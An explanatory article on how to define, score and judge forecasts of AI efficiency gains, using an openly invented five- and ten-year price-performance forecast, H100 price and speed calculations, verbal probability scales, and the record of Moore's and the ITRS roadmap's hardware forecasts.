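# Judging forecasts of AI efficiency gains over five and ten years

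## What a forecast of AI efficiency claims

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems run on computation, which has become far cheaper over several decades. A forecast of AI efficiency is a prediction of how much more computation a dollar or a unit of electricity will provide, or how much less computation a given result will take, by some date. The gains come from better chips and better methods for using them. Forecasters usually express the improvement as a multiple, such as "four times better within five years".

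The unit of computation is the FLOP (floating-point operation), a single arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. A chip's speed is the number of these it performs per second, written FLOP/s, and a good AI chip performs around 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. The size of a training run, the long computation in which a model learns from data, is the total number of FLOP it uses. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP.

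### What the multiple measures

Price-performance is the computation that one dollar buys, in FLOP per dollar. A chip that costs $20,000 and performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s provides 5 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per dollar. If it runs at full speed for four years, about 126 million seconds, each dollar buys roughly 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. A successor that is four times as fast and costs $40,000 has twice the price-performance. Published series often report FLOP/s per dollar instead, as Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) does. Both measures show the same improvement as long as old and new chips last equally long.

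The measured gain in price-performance also depends on which prices are used and in which year's dollars. The research group Epoch AI uses purchase prices in constant 2025 dollars. It estimates that Nvidia's H100, a best-selling AI chip, sold for $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025. After adjusting for inflation, the price-performance of the same chip rose by a quarter. Rental prices would give a different series, as would another measure of performance. Epoch AI uses the theoretical peak on each chip's specification sheet, but useful output can grow at a different rate. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li found that raw computing capacity grew only 2.6 times over the same period.

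Energy efficiency is the amount of computation a chip performs per joule of electricity. Manufacturers report it in FLOP/s per watt, which equals FLOP per joule because a watt is one joule per second. The H100 reaches up to 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP per joule, according to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). At that efficiency, the chips alone use about two gigawatt-hours in a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, and chips twice as efficient would use about one.

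Algorithmic efficiency is the factor by which better methods, rather than better chips, reduce the computation needed to train a model to a fixed performance. If an older method needs 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to reach a certain test score and a newer one needs 2 × 10²⁴, algorithmic efficiency has improved by a factor of 4. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) used this definition in *Algorithmic progress in language models* and estimated that the computation needed had halved about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) showed that the measured rate depends strongly on which older method is used for comparison.

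Some methods, such as letting a model reason step by step before it answers, improve its performance without reducing the computation needed for training. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) measures these improvements by their compute-equivalent gain ("compute" means computation). This is an estimate of how many times more training computation the model would have needed to perform as well without the method. If a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP performs, with the method, like one trained with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the gain is 5.

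Effective compute is physical computation multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If a developer moves from a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP to one of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and adopts methods that are 3 times as efficient, its effective compute grows by a factor of 15. Matching the new run with the old methods would take 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Price at fixed capability is what users pay to run a model that reaches a given test score. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) report that scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents, a 725-fold drop. Across five tests, the price fell by an average factor of 13 a year. This measure combines the effects of cheaper chips, better methods, smaller models and changes in the seller's profit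 margin. Roodman and Bye suspect that margins explain part of the pattern, since prices fall fastest just after a new level of performance appears, when its first seller can briefly charge a premium.

A multiple means little unless the forecaster names the measure. "Ten times better in five years" would be an ambitious forecast for energy efficiency, but for price at fixed capability it would imply that the recent decline in price had nearly stopped.

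### Converting rates

Forecasters express the same pace of improvement as an annual factor, as a doubling time, or in orders of magnitude (powers of ten) a year. If efficiency doubles every *T* years, then

- the annual factor is 2^(1/*T*);
- the improvement over *h* years is 2^(*h*/*T*);
- the orders of magnitude gained each year are log₁₀(2)/*T*, or about 0.301/*T*.

A doubling every 2.5 years means growth by a factor of 2^0.4, or about 1.32, each year. Two doublings in five years give a factor of 4, and four doublings in ten years give a factor of 16. This pace is 0.12 orders of magnitude a year, so a tenfold gain takes a little over eight years. An older Epoch AI study of graphics chips, which run most AI, reported almost exactly the same pace: a doubling in 2.46 years, a tenfold gain in 8.17 years, and 0.122 orders of magnitude a year.

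| Doubling time | Annual factor | Orders of magnitude a year | After five years | After ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 1.26 | 0.10 | 3.2× | 10× |
| 2.5 years | 1.32 | 0.12 | 4× | 16× |
| 2 years | 1.41 | 0.15 | 5.7× | 32× |
| 1.74 years | 1.49 | 0.17 | 7.3× | 54× |
| 1 year | 2 | 0.30 | 32× | 1,024× |
| 8 months | 2.83 | 0.45 | 181× | 32,768× |

Converting a falling price to a yearly factor takes one more step, which is to divide 1 by the fraction of the price that remains after a year. Roodman and Bye's prices fell 47% a quarter, so 53% of the price remained after each quarter. After four quarters, 0.53⁴ of the original price remained, or about 8%. Dividing 1 by 0.53⁴ gives their factor of 13 a year.

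Small errors in the annual rate compound. If a forecaster rounds an annual factor of 1.32 down to 1.3, the projection is 3.7 times instead of 4 after five years, and 13.8 times instead of 16 after ten. An annual factor of 1.4 would give 5.4 and 29. In general, if the true annual factor is *r* times the assumed one, the forecast is off by a factor of *r* raised to the number of years, so the error factor at ten years is the square of the one at five.

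The uncertainty in real data is much larger than a rounding error. Epoch AI estimates that the price-performance of AI chips sold between 2023 and 2025 rose 49% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. If growth continued at a rate within that interval, price-performance would multiply by 4.7 to 12.6 in five years and by 22 to 159 in ten. Those ranges reflect only the uncertainty about the past average, and growth was uneven over that period. Price-performance rose 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's next generation of chips. Over five years, the slower rate would produce a gain of about a third and the faster rate a 32-fold increase.

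### An invented forecast, and what kind it is

No real person made the forecast that serves as the worked example from here on. In December 2026 an invented forecaster says:

- AI price-performance will be at least 4 times better by the end of 2031 (high confidence);
- AI price-performance will be at least 16 times better by the end of 2036 (moderate confidence).

The horizon of a forecast is the time between making it and the date it refers to, here five and ten years. Both lines of the forecast correspond to a doubling every 2.5 years, so the ten-year line only requires the same pace to continue for twice as long. Nobody can score the forecast until the forecaster says which chips and prices count and what probability "high confidence" stands for.

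The words "at least" make each line a floor claim, a forecast that a quantity will reach a stated level or higher. A forecast that price-performance in 2031 will be at least 4 times better is right if the improvement turns out to be 7 times, or even 70. An outcome of 7 would count against a forecast of a value, such as "about 4 times". A forecaster who thinks the outcome is equally likely to land above or below 4 gives the floor of 4 a 50% chance, so anyone highly confident in that floor must expect something comfortably above it. People easily misread such a floor as a best guess.

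A prediction interval makes such expectations explicit by giving a range that should contain the outcome with a stated probability, such as 80%. If the invented forecaster's 80% interval for 2031 ran from 4 to 13 times, with the remaining 20% split evenly above and below, there would be a 90% chance of a gain of at least 4 times. The forecaster's middle estimate might be near 7, about what growth of 49% a year would produce. Epoch AI's range of 36% to 66% describes average growth in past years and does not allow for the trend changing, so it is not a prediction interval.

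A chipmaker that announces a tenfold gain in energy efficiency by 2030 is setting a target, without saying how likely it is to reach it. The announcement is some evidence that the gain will happen, since the company can direct money and engineers towards it. But the company may have picked the number to impress investors, or picked one it was sure to reach.

Other claims are conditional projections, which describe what will happen if something else holds. *AI in 2030*, an Epoch AI study commissioned by Google DeepMind, projects that "on current trends" the largest models of 2030 will take 1,000 times the compute of the largest models at the time of writing. Readers who quote this as a plain forecast leave out its condition. If investment collapsed in 2028, the projection would not have been wrong, because current trends would not have continued. But a collapse would count against the study's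 separate forecast that exponential growth will likely continue to 2030 across all the key trends.

How far to trust a forecaster's confidence depends on calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives 50 separate events an 80% chance each, about 40 of them happen. The worked example has only two outcomes, one in 2031 and one in 2036, and a shortfall in the first would make a shortfall in the second more likely. Judging the invented forecaster's calibration would require a longer record.

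### Who relies on such forecasts

Researchers who estimate when AI will match human abilities ("AI timelines") often base their estimates on efficiency forecasts. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report *Biological Anchors* projected spending on computation, the price of computation and algorithmic efficiency to estimate when together they would supply enough effective compute for human-level AI. Its central estimate fell in the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares Cotra's assumed growth in effective compute, 3.6 times a year, with a later estimate of 10.7 times. Over five years, the first rate gives a 600-fold increase and the second a 140,000-fold increase. Most of the gap came from algorithmic efficiency, which Cotra had assumed would grow about 30% a year, against a later estimate of 200%. Astral Codex Ten considers the resulting date about twenty years too late. That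 judgement relies on present expectations, since human-level AI has not arrived, but anyone who planned around the 2050s may have expected it too late.

Electricity planners also need forecasts of AI efficiency, because power stations and grid connections take years to build. The International Energy Agency (IEA) projects in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that data centres' electricity consumption will roughly double, from 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 to 950 in 2030. It attributes AI's share to efficiency, the number of users and what they use the models for, all of which are changing fast. Efficiency alone can change the forecast considerably. For a fixed amount of computation, chips that improve 30% a year need 45% more electricity after five years than chips that improve 40% a year. Even faster gains may not reduce electricity use, since Epoch AI's *AI energy use*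 notes that demand for computation has grown faster than hardware has improved. The IEA warns that a mismatch between power infrastructure and data-centre demand could raise electricity prices in some places.

Lawmakers rely on efficiency forecasts, knowingly or not, whenever they write a quantity of computation into a rule. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, part of the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model counts as having "high impact capabilities" once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission must amend the figure when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary. These two kinds of progress have opposite effects. Better price-performance lets more firms cross the threshold. Clark (2024), in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, predicted that the EU would regulate many more companies than it had anticipated, because so many could already afford a training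 run of that size. If the worked example holds, a run that costs $10 million in December 2026 will cost at most $2.5 million by the end of 2031.

Better algorithms let developers train capable models with less compute, so those models can fall below a fixed compute threshold. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) argues that a threshold meant to stop the training of dangerous models has to come down as methods improve, and cites estimates that they improve by a factor of 3 to 60 a year. A model that needs 10²⁵ FLOP today would need about 10²⁴ in two years at the low estimate, and less than 3 × 10²¹ at the high one. If a regulator lowered the threshold according to the low estimate and the high one was true, the threshold would be 400 times too high after two years.

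## Turning a forecast into a statement that can be scored

In January 2032, two people could look back at the first line of the invented forecast and disagree about whether it came true. One might compare the purchase prices of chips and find a fivefold gain, while the other compared hourly rents and found a threefold one. The forecaster can prevent this dispute by settling eight things in advance, in this order:

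1. The quantity, such as price-performance or energy efficiency.
2. The baseline: a named chip or model, a date, and the measured value on that date.
3. The price basis: purchase or rental, from what kind of seller, and in which year's dollars.
4. The numerical precision, which is the number of bits the chip uses for each number.
5. The utilisation, which is the share of its peak speed that the chip reaches in real work.
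6. The end date.
7. The source that will decide the outcome, with a substitute in case it stops publishing.
8. The probability, as a number.

A 2022 forecasting tournament came close to this standard. Participants forecast the lowest price, in 2021 dollars, of a billion FLOP/s from a widely used processor at the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050 (Hadshar, 2023, *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*). That wording fixes the quantity, the currency and the dates, though people could still argue over "widely used". Some participants started from outdated data and unknowingly predicted that computation would cost more in future than it already did. Forecasters can catch this mistake by writing the current value next to their prediction.

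### One chip under twelve definitions

The H100, on sale throughout 2024 and 2025, shows how much the price basis, precision and utilisation matter. In the chip's datasheet, NVIDIA (2024) lists a speed of 1,979 teraFLOPS (trillion FLOP/s) in 16-bit arithmetic for the version that goes into large servers. NVIDIA explains in a footnote that this figure assumes "sparsity", a shortcut that lets the chip skip some multiplications by zero. Without the shortcut, the chip's 16-bit peak is half that, about 990 teraFLOPS.

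A forecaster who writes only "32-bit" could mean either of two H100 speeds, which differ about sevenfold. In full 32-bit arithmetic the H100 reaches 67 teraFLOPS. It also has a format called TF32, which takes in 32-bit numbers but rounds them before multiplying. The listed TF32 speed is 989 teraFLOPS, again with an asterisk, so the ordinary peak is about 495.

Prices are less certain than speeds. According to GMI Cloud's *How Much Does It Cost to Rent or Buy NVIDIA H100 GPUs* (2025), one H100 cost between $25,000 and $40,000 in November 2025. GMI Cloud rents out H100s, so it has a reason to make buying look expensive, but Epoch AI's estimate of $26,000 is within that range. The calculation below uses $30,000; at $26,000, every purchase figure would be 15% higher. For rents, the calculation uses $2 an hour. The price history in *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, from the chip-industry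 research firm SemiAnalysis, shows that the middle half of one-year contracts cost between $1.45 and $2.00 an hour in November 2025.

For a chip that its owner buys and runs in 16-bit arithmetic at full speed for four years:

- 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s × 1.26 × 10⁸ seconds = 1.25 × 10²³ FLOP;
- 1.25 × 10²³ FLOP ÷ $30,000 = 4.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar.

For the same chip on an hourly rental:

- 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s × 3,600 seconds = 3.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP;
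- 3.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP ÷ $2 = 1.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar.

Chips never run at their peak in real work. Cotra assumed one-third utilisation in her 2020 report and raised it to about half in her 2022 update. Using 40%, a value between the two, means multiplying each result by 0.4. The table gives all twelve answers in FLOP per dollar.

| Arithmetic | Peak speed (teraFLOPS) | Bought, full speed | Bought, 40% | Rented, full speed | Rented, 40% |
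|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 990 | 4.2 × 10¹⁸ | 1.7 × 10¹⁸ | 1.8 × 10¹⁸ | 7.1 × 10¹⁷ |
| 32-bit (TF32) | 495 | 2.1 × 10¹⁸ | 8.3 × 10¹⁷ | 8.9 × 10¹⁷ | 3.6 × 10¹⁷ |
| 32-bit (full) | 67 | 2.8 × 10¹⁷ | 1.1 × 10¹⁷ | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ | 4.8 × 10¹⁶ |

All twelve answers describe the same chip in the same month. If TF32 counts as 32-bit, they range from 3.6 × 10¹⁷ to 4.2 × 10¹⁸, a twelvefold spread. With full 32-bit arithmetic, the lowest answer is 4.8 × 10¹⁶ and the spread is almost ninetyfold.

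Renting an H100 for four years at $2 an hour costs about $70,000, more than twice its purchase price, largely because the rent also covers the server, network, electricity, building and owner's profit. A buyer has to pay for most of these too. GMI Cloud puts a complete server with eight H100s at $200,000 to $400,000, or as much as $50,000 per chip. A calculation that uses only the chip's purchase price therefore overstates how much computation a dollar buys.

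When a forecast is a multiple, utilisation and the chip's lifetime cancel out, provided each is the same for the old chip and the new one. But changing the definition of performance between measurements can create a false gain. Suppose someone measures the baseline in 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation and the outcome in 8-bit arithmetic at 100% utilisation. The H100 is twice as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit, so the change of definition produces a gain of 2 × 2.5, or 5 times. The worked example's five-year forecast would then come true with the same chip at the same price.

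Differences like these have already led forecasters to different figures. Cotra's figure for FLOP per dollar was more than five times the tournament's, and Hadshar attributes most of the gap to which price each used. The tournament asked about the retail price at launch, while Cotra allowed for large companies paying a half or a third of that.

### Choosing the baseline date and the deciding source

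The choice of starting month matters because GPU rents can rise as well as fall. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that the price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, as demand for AI outran the supply of chips. The H100's performance per dollar of rent therefore fell 28% in five months. A forecast of a fourfold gain from the March level would have a target 28% lower than the same forecast from the October level. Averaging the baseline over a year would make the target depend less on the starting month.

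The choice of source can matter as much as the date. SemiAnalysis also publishes a composite index, which combines contract prices with those that cloud companies post publicly and gives the largest companies more weight. Over the same months, the composite fell only from $2.84 to $2.80, while the contract price rose nearly 40%. Prices vary even more between individual sellers. IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026) found H100s renting for between $1.38 and $12.29 an hour in July 2026.

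For a forecast about what AI companies pay, the contract price is the better choice. SemiAnalysis points out that most rentals are under contracts of six months or longer and that posted prices often lag contract prices. But the firm gets its contract prices from a survey of more than 100 buyers and sellers, so outsiders cannot check individual prices, and the survey may not exist in 2036. A ten-year forecast therefore needs a substitute source. It also needs a rule for choosing the chip at the end date, because forecasters cannot name a chip that does not exist yet.

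Whoever decides the outcome must also be able to observe it. Another tournament question was how much the largest AI experiment would cost, and its rules counted unreleased models. Cotra expected the most expensive run to be for an unreleased model. The participants did not discuss this possibility, and Hadshar could not tell whether they disagreed with Cotra, overlooked it or misunderstood the rules.

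### Forecasts about software

For algorithmic efficiency, the forecaster has to specify a fixed level of performance instead of a price basis and numerical precision. The forecast should name a test and a score, and state how many attempts the model gets and whether it may use tools. Roodman and Bye found that prices fall fastest at first, so a price forecast that starts from a record score is easier to meet than one that starts from a score many models can reach. Developers can also tune their models to a well-known test, so a newer model may match the old score cheaply without matching the older model's general ability. Keeping the test questions secret gives some protection against this.

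The forecaster also has to say how to count distillation, in which a small model is trained on the outputs of a larger one. Suppose that in 2026 it takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train a model to a certain score. In 2031 a developer uses 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train a large model and 10²⁴ FLOP to distil it into a small one that reaches the same score. If only the small model's training counts, algorithmic efficiency has improved tenfold. If both count, the developer has used about twice as much computation as in 2026. If the developer distils ten small models from the large one and divides the large model's training computation equally among them, each takes 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a gain of 3.3 times.

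The right rule depends on who needs the forecast. A company that can already get outputs from a large model only needs to count the computation used to build the small one. A regulator who wants to know how much computation it takes to build such a small model from scratch has to count the computation used for both models.

Efficiency in training and efficiency in use can also move in opposite directions. A developer might train a smaller model on more data, so that training takes twice the computation but each answer takes a quarter as much. Training is then half as efficient and use is four times as efficient. Letting a model reason for longer before it answers can have the reverse effect, because a model with less training can reach the same score but uses more computation for each answer. The forecast "AI models will be ten times more efficient" could therefore be true of training and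 false of use, or the other way round.

### What "high confidence" can mean

Forecasters often express the last item on the checklist, the probability, in words. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) note in *Verbal probabilities* that people commonly prefer to express uncertainty in words rather than numbers, although they interpret the same words differently.

People can take the same phrase to mean very different odds, as US intelligence officials found in 1951. The CIA's Board of National Estimates had reported that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a member of the board, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that he had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. This startled the chairman of the State Department's planning staff, because he and his colleagues had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members what odds they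 had in mind when they agreed on the phrase, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

Kent and a colleague made a table assigning numbers to five phrases. "Probable" meant 75%, give or take about 12 points, and "almost certain" meant 93%, give or take about 6. They wanted analysts to use "possible" only for events whose odds nobody could estimate. Some colleagues resisted, and one accused Kent of giving language a "bogus precision". But Wark reported in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* that a survey had found general agreement on "probable" and its equivalents, though much disagreement on other expressions.

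US intelligence analysts now follow Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by ODNI, the office that oversees the country's intelligence agencies. It sets seven bands of likelihood, from "almost no chance" (1–5%) to "almost certain" (95–99%). Analysts use a separate scale, which includes "high confidence", for how far they trust the evidence and reasoning behind a judgement. They must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence.

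The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has used "high confidence" in both senses. In guidance for its authors, the IPCC (2005) defined it as about an 8 in 10 chance of being correct, and "medium confidence" as about 5 in 10. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, kept the words but removed the numbers. Confidence now reflects the quality of the evidence and the agreement among experts, and a separate scale expresses likelihood. According to the account that comes with the IPCC's *Annex A* (2017), the change followed criticism from outside reviewers, who had recommended that authors stop using the confidence scale to assign subjective probabilities to ill-defined outcomes. The same objection applies to AI forecasts, so the checklist puts the probability last, after the outcome has been defined.

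| Scale | "Likely" | "Very likely" or "highly likely" | "High confidence" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kent | 75%, give or take about 12 points | 93%, give or take about 6 points | Not on the scale |
| IPCC, 2005 | Over 66% | Over 90% | About 80% |
| Mastrandrea and colleagues, for the IPCC | 66–100% | 90–100% | Strength of evidence and agreement |
| ODNI, Directive 203 | 55–80% | 80–95% | Trust in the basis of the judgement |

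The invented forecaster's "high confidence" could therefore mean that the probability is 80% or that the price data are good. Someone with twenty years of reliable price records might still give a fourfold gain only a 60% chance. In a real example from Saylor Academy's *Looking at the Fine Print*, US intelligence agencies judged "with high confidence" that Iran would be unable to produce enough plutonium for a weapon before about 2015, but didn't say how likely this was.

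Even specialists struggle to separate probability from confidence. In a 2019 paper, researchers at the National Intelligence University wrote that Directive 203 had never defined its confidence levels, that agencies disagreed about the criteria, and that analysts seemed to choose "moderate" by default. They also argued that the quality of evidence limits which probabilities make sense. They called it nonsensical to say that an invasion will "almost certainly" happen and then express low confidence in that judgement. Similarly, a forecaster with weak evidence about AI efficiency in 2036 should give a less extreme probability, rather than state 95% and add a warning about the data.

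Experiments show that readers often misread probabilities expressed only in words. David Budescu and colleagues gave members of the public in 24 countries sentences from IPCC reports. The IPCC uses "very likely" for a probability above 90%, but Fordham Now, the news site of Budescu's university, reports that the vast majority of readers took it to mean around 70%. *Lost in translation?* found that British readers' interpretations differed somewhat from the IPCC's definitions, while Chinese readers' interpretations differed much more and varied more from person to person.

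Each person tends to interpret a probability word fairly consistently. According to research reviewed in *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, someone who takes "likely" to mean at least 50% will usually do so again, while another person may consistently take it to mean at least 75%. A forecaster can therefore use a word consistently for years without noticing that readers understand it differently.

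Printing the numbers next to the words helps. In Budescu's study, this doubled the share of readers who interpreted the most extreme terms as the IPCC intended. *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes* describes a similar test of NATO's scale, in which 1,202 people saw only words, only numerical ranges, or both. The two groups that saw numbers agreed with NATO's definitions significantly better than the group that saw only words. Budescu (2016) recommended that the IPCC combine words and numbers, and let authors give a narrower range where the evidence allows, such as "likely (65%–75%)".

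These experiments tested likelihood words, and "high confidence" is probably harder to interpret because it has two official meanings. Which meaning is used affects any later test of calibration. Suppose a forecaster makes 20 separate predictions with high confidence and 15 come true. If the phrase meant 70%, we would expect about 14 successes, so the record looks good. If it meant 95%, we would expect about 19, so the forecaster was badly overconfident.

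### The worked example, rewritten

Asked for numbers, the invented forecaster gives 80% for "high confidence", which matches the IPCC's 2005 scale, and 60% for "moderate confidence". The two lines of the forecast become:

- In the last quarter of 2031, the best AI chip on the market will have at least 4 times the price-performance of the best AI chip on the market in the last quarter of 2026. Probability: 80%.
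- In the last quarter of 2036, the best AI chip on the market will have at least 16 times the price-performance of the best AI chip on the market in the last quarter of 2026. Probability: 60%.

Both statements use the same definitions. Price-performance is the number of operations a chip could do in four years at its peak 16-bit speed without sparsity, divided by its average purchase price that quarter in 2026 dollars. The best chip is the one with the highest price-performance among those that sold at least 100,000 units in the previous twelve months, which rules out prototypes and clearance sales. Speeds come from the manufacturers' specifications, and sales and prices come from Epoch AI's estimates. If Epoch AI no longer publishes them, the price is the median quote from three dealers, and sales come from the manufacturers' reports. If manufacturers no longer list a 16-bit speed in 2036,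 the speed at the next higher precision counts instead.

The forecaster publishes the name, price and price-performance of the baseline chip as soon as the 2026 figures are available. If that chip were an H100 at $30,000, the thresholds would be 1.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per dollar in 2031 and 6.7 × 10¹⁹ in 2036. These definitions exclude savings on electricity and gains from 8-bit or 4-bit arithmetic, which need separate forecasts because adding them later would change the question.

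Many published claims about AI efficiency would be hard to rewrite in this way, because no outcome could prove them wrong. The usual signs are:

- The end date is missing or keeps moving, as in "within the next few years".
- The forecaster promises better "AI efficiency" without naming a measure, and can later pick whichever one improved most.
- Products already on sale meet the threshold. This happens easily when the baseline is a chip that came out several years before the forecast.
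- The key verb is "could" or "may", which is compatible with any outcome.
- The forecast holds only "barring major disruption", and the forecaster decides what counts as a disruption. Any shortage of chips can then excuse a miss.
- The proof would be an unreleased model or chip that outsiders cannot examine.
- The probability is a word that the forecaster can redefine. After a miss, "high confidence" turns out to have described the quality of the data.

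## How well the computing industry's hardware forecasts have held

The invented forecaster gives an 80% chance to a fourfold gain by 2031. One check on that number is the base rate, which is how often comparable forecasts have come true. Engineers have published dated, numerical forecasts of computer hardware since 1965, and most of those dates have now passed. Some of the forecasts were really targets, and a company that meets its own target has shown skill at building chips rather than at predicting them.

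### Moore's forecasts of 1965 and 1975

The best-known forecast comes from Gordon Moore's *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), which he wrote as head of research at the chipmaker Fairchild. Moore reasoned that putting more components on a chip spreads its cost over more of them but also raises the chance that a defect ruins the chip, so the cost per component is lowest at some number of components. That number was 50 in 1965 and had been doubling roughly every year. Moore expected it to reach about 1,000 in 1970, at a tenth of the 1965 cost per component, and 65,000 in 1975.

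Moore based his forecast on only five data points, from 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. He wrote that the rate would "certainly" continue for a few years and that the longer term was "a bit more uncertain", though he saw no reason for a change within ten years. *Moore on Moore* quotes him as saying later that he was only trying to show that the technology had a future.

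Moore (1975), by then at Intel, reported in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* that the complexity of chips had about doubled every year. That makes the forecast correct, but he had changed the measure. In 1965 he forecast the number of components per chip at which the cost per component is lowest, whereas in 1975 he plotted the most complex chips on sale, which can have more components than that. His data point for 1975 was also a type of memory chip that packs components almost as tightly as possible.

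Moore then split the growth since 1959 into its causes. Chips had become 20 times larger in area, and finer lines had made them 32 times denser. Together these explain a 640-fold increase. The total was about 65,000-fold, so the remaining factor of 100 had to come from cleverer design, mostly from wasting less of the chip's surface. He saw no obstacle to larger chips or finer lines, but little wasted surface was left, and he thought design could add at most another factor of four. He therefore expected growth to slow to a doubling every two years by about 1980, but still expected "several million" components within ten years.

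Five doublings from 65,000 components give 2.1 million in 1985. The million-bit memory chips then coming to market used a transistor and a capacitor for each bit, so they had more than two million components. Intel's 386 processor of the same year had only 275,000 transistors. The second forecast was therefore about right for memory and several times too high for processors. The slower pace lasted far longer than Moore had claimed. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Moore's Law proposed* describes a doubling about every 24 months over some 40 years.

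### Clock speeds and the end of Dennard scaling

In 1965 Moore also thought that so many components would not overheat a chip, because smaller circuits can run faster on the same power per unit of area. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out the rule behind this, now known as Dennard scaling.

The power that a circuit turns into heat is *P* = α*CFV*², where *C* is its capacitance (the charge it stores per volt), *F* the clock frequency, *V* the voltage and α the share of the circuit that switches in an average clock cycle. Suppose engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor to 0.7 of its former size:

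- its capacitance falls to 0.7 of what it was;
- its voltage can also fall to 0.7, so *V*² falls to about half;
- it switches about 1.4 times as fast;
- its power is therefore 0.7 × 0.5 × 1.4, or about half;
- twice as many transistors fit in the same area, so the heat per unit of area stays the same.

The rule depends on lowering the voltage. If the voltage stays the same, each smaller, faster transistor uses as much power as the old one, and the heat per unit of area doubles with every generation. Transistors leak a little current even when they are off, and the leak grows quickly as their switch-on voltage falls. Dennard's team pointed out in 1974 that this behaviour does not scale.

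According to *Yearly Update* (Kogge and Resnick, 2013), a report for Sandia National Laboratories, voltages had fallen to a quarter of their early level by about 2001, then almost stopped falling. Power per chip had already risen from about one watt to more than a hundred, close to the most that cheap air cooling can remove. From 2004 on, processors stayed at about 3 GHz, or three billion clock cycles a second.

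The chip industry's own planners had expected much higher clock speeds. *The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (ITRS, 2001), which had more than 800 contributors, lists expected values for dozens of chip properties up to 2016. It shows clock speeds rising from 1.7 GHz in 2001 to 5.6 GHz in 2006, 11.5 GHz in 2010 and 28.8 GHz in 2016. The forecast for 2006 was almost twice the actual speed, and the one for 2010 was almost four times the actual speed.

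Kahng (2002), who chaired the roadmap's design group, explained in *ITRS-2001 Overview* that clock speeds used to double with each generation of chips because transistors became 1.4 times as fast and designers cut the number of steps in each cycle by a similar factor. He said designers were running out of steps to cut, so the roadmap allowed for slower growth, much as Moore had in 1975. Kogge and Resnick found that the roadmap's figures for transistor speed were about right, but the planners wrongly assumed that chips could run as fast as their transistors allowed.

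The planners were also slow to correct the error. In 2006, two years after clock speeds had stalled, the updated roadmap still implied 20 GHz by 2012, nearly seven times the actual figure. *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?*, a comparison of successive editions, shows that the planners first counted a chip's maximum power as a limit on its clock speed in 2007. They then cut the expected growth in clock speed from about 17% a year to 8%. Kogge and Resnick found that 8% was still too high. The planners cut the rate again in 2012, to 4.3%.

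### Roadmap numbers as targets

The ITRS planners may not have meant their numbers as forecasts. Kahng listed "requirement" versus "prediction" among the tensions in the project. The planners marked many entries as "red bricks", meaning requirements that nobody yet knew how to meet. ITRS notes that chipmakers often treat the figures as targets to reach ahead of schedule, which soon makes the figures obsolete.

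Chip features shrank faster than the 1994 roadmap predicted, with dimensions falling by 30% every two years between 1995 and 2001 instead of every three. Over those six years, the number of transistors per unit of area rose eightfold, rather than the fourfold the roadmap implied. Companies could beat this target by spending more on equipment, but spending could not make a 20 GHz processor cool enough to sell at an ordinary price.

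Readers often lose the distinction between targets and measurements. *Microprocessor Clock Speed, Hz, Logarithmic*, a chart from the website for Ray Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*, uses measurements for 1976 to 1999 and roadmap targets for 2001 to 2016. It combines them in one series, so more than a third of the years show targets that the industry missed.

The 2001 roadmap was more accurate on other quantities, such as the half-pitch, which is half the distance between neighbouring wires on a chip and shows how finely manufacturers can build. The planners expected a half-pitch of 45 nanometres for processors in 2010 and 32 in 2013. According to Tech Design Forum's *Latest ITRS underlines slowdown in interconnect and IC scaling*, the actual figure was 40 in both years. The nine-year forecast was therefore slightly cautious, and the twelve-year forecast was too optimistic.

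The planners expected a high-performance processor to have 4.4 billion transistors in 2013. An article on MacSurfer from about 2015 gives 4.3 billion for a high-end Intel server chip, so the forecast was no more than about two years early. But wires spaced for 40 nanometres instead of 32 take up more than 1.5 times the area, so chipmakers probably needed larger chips to reach that count.

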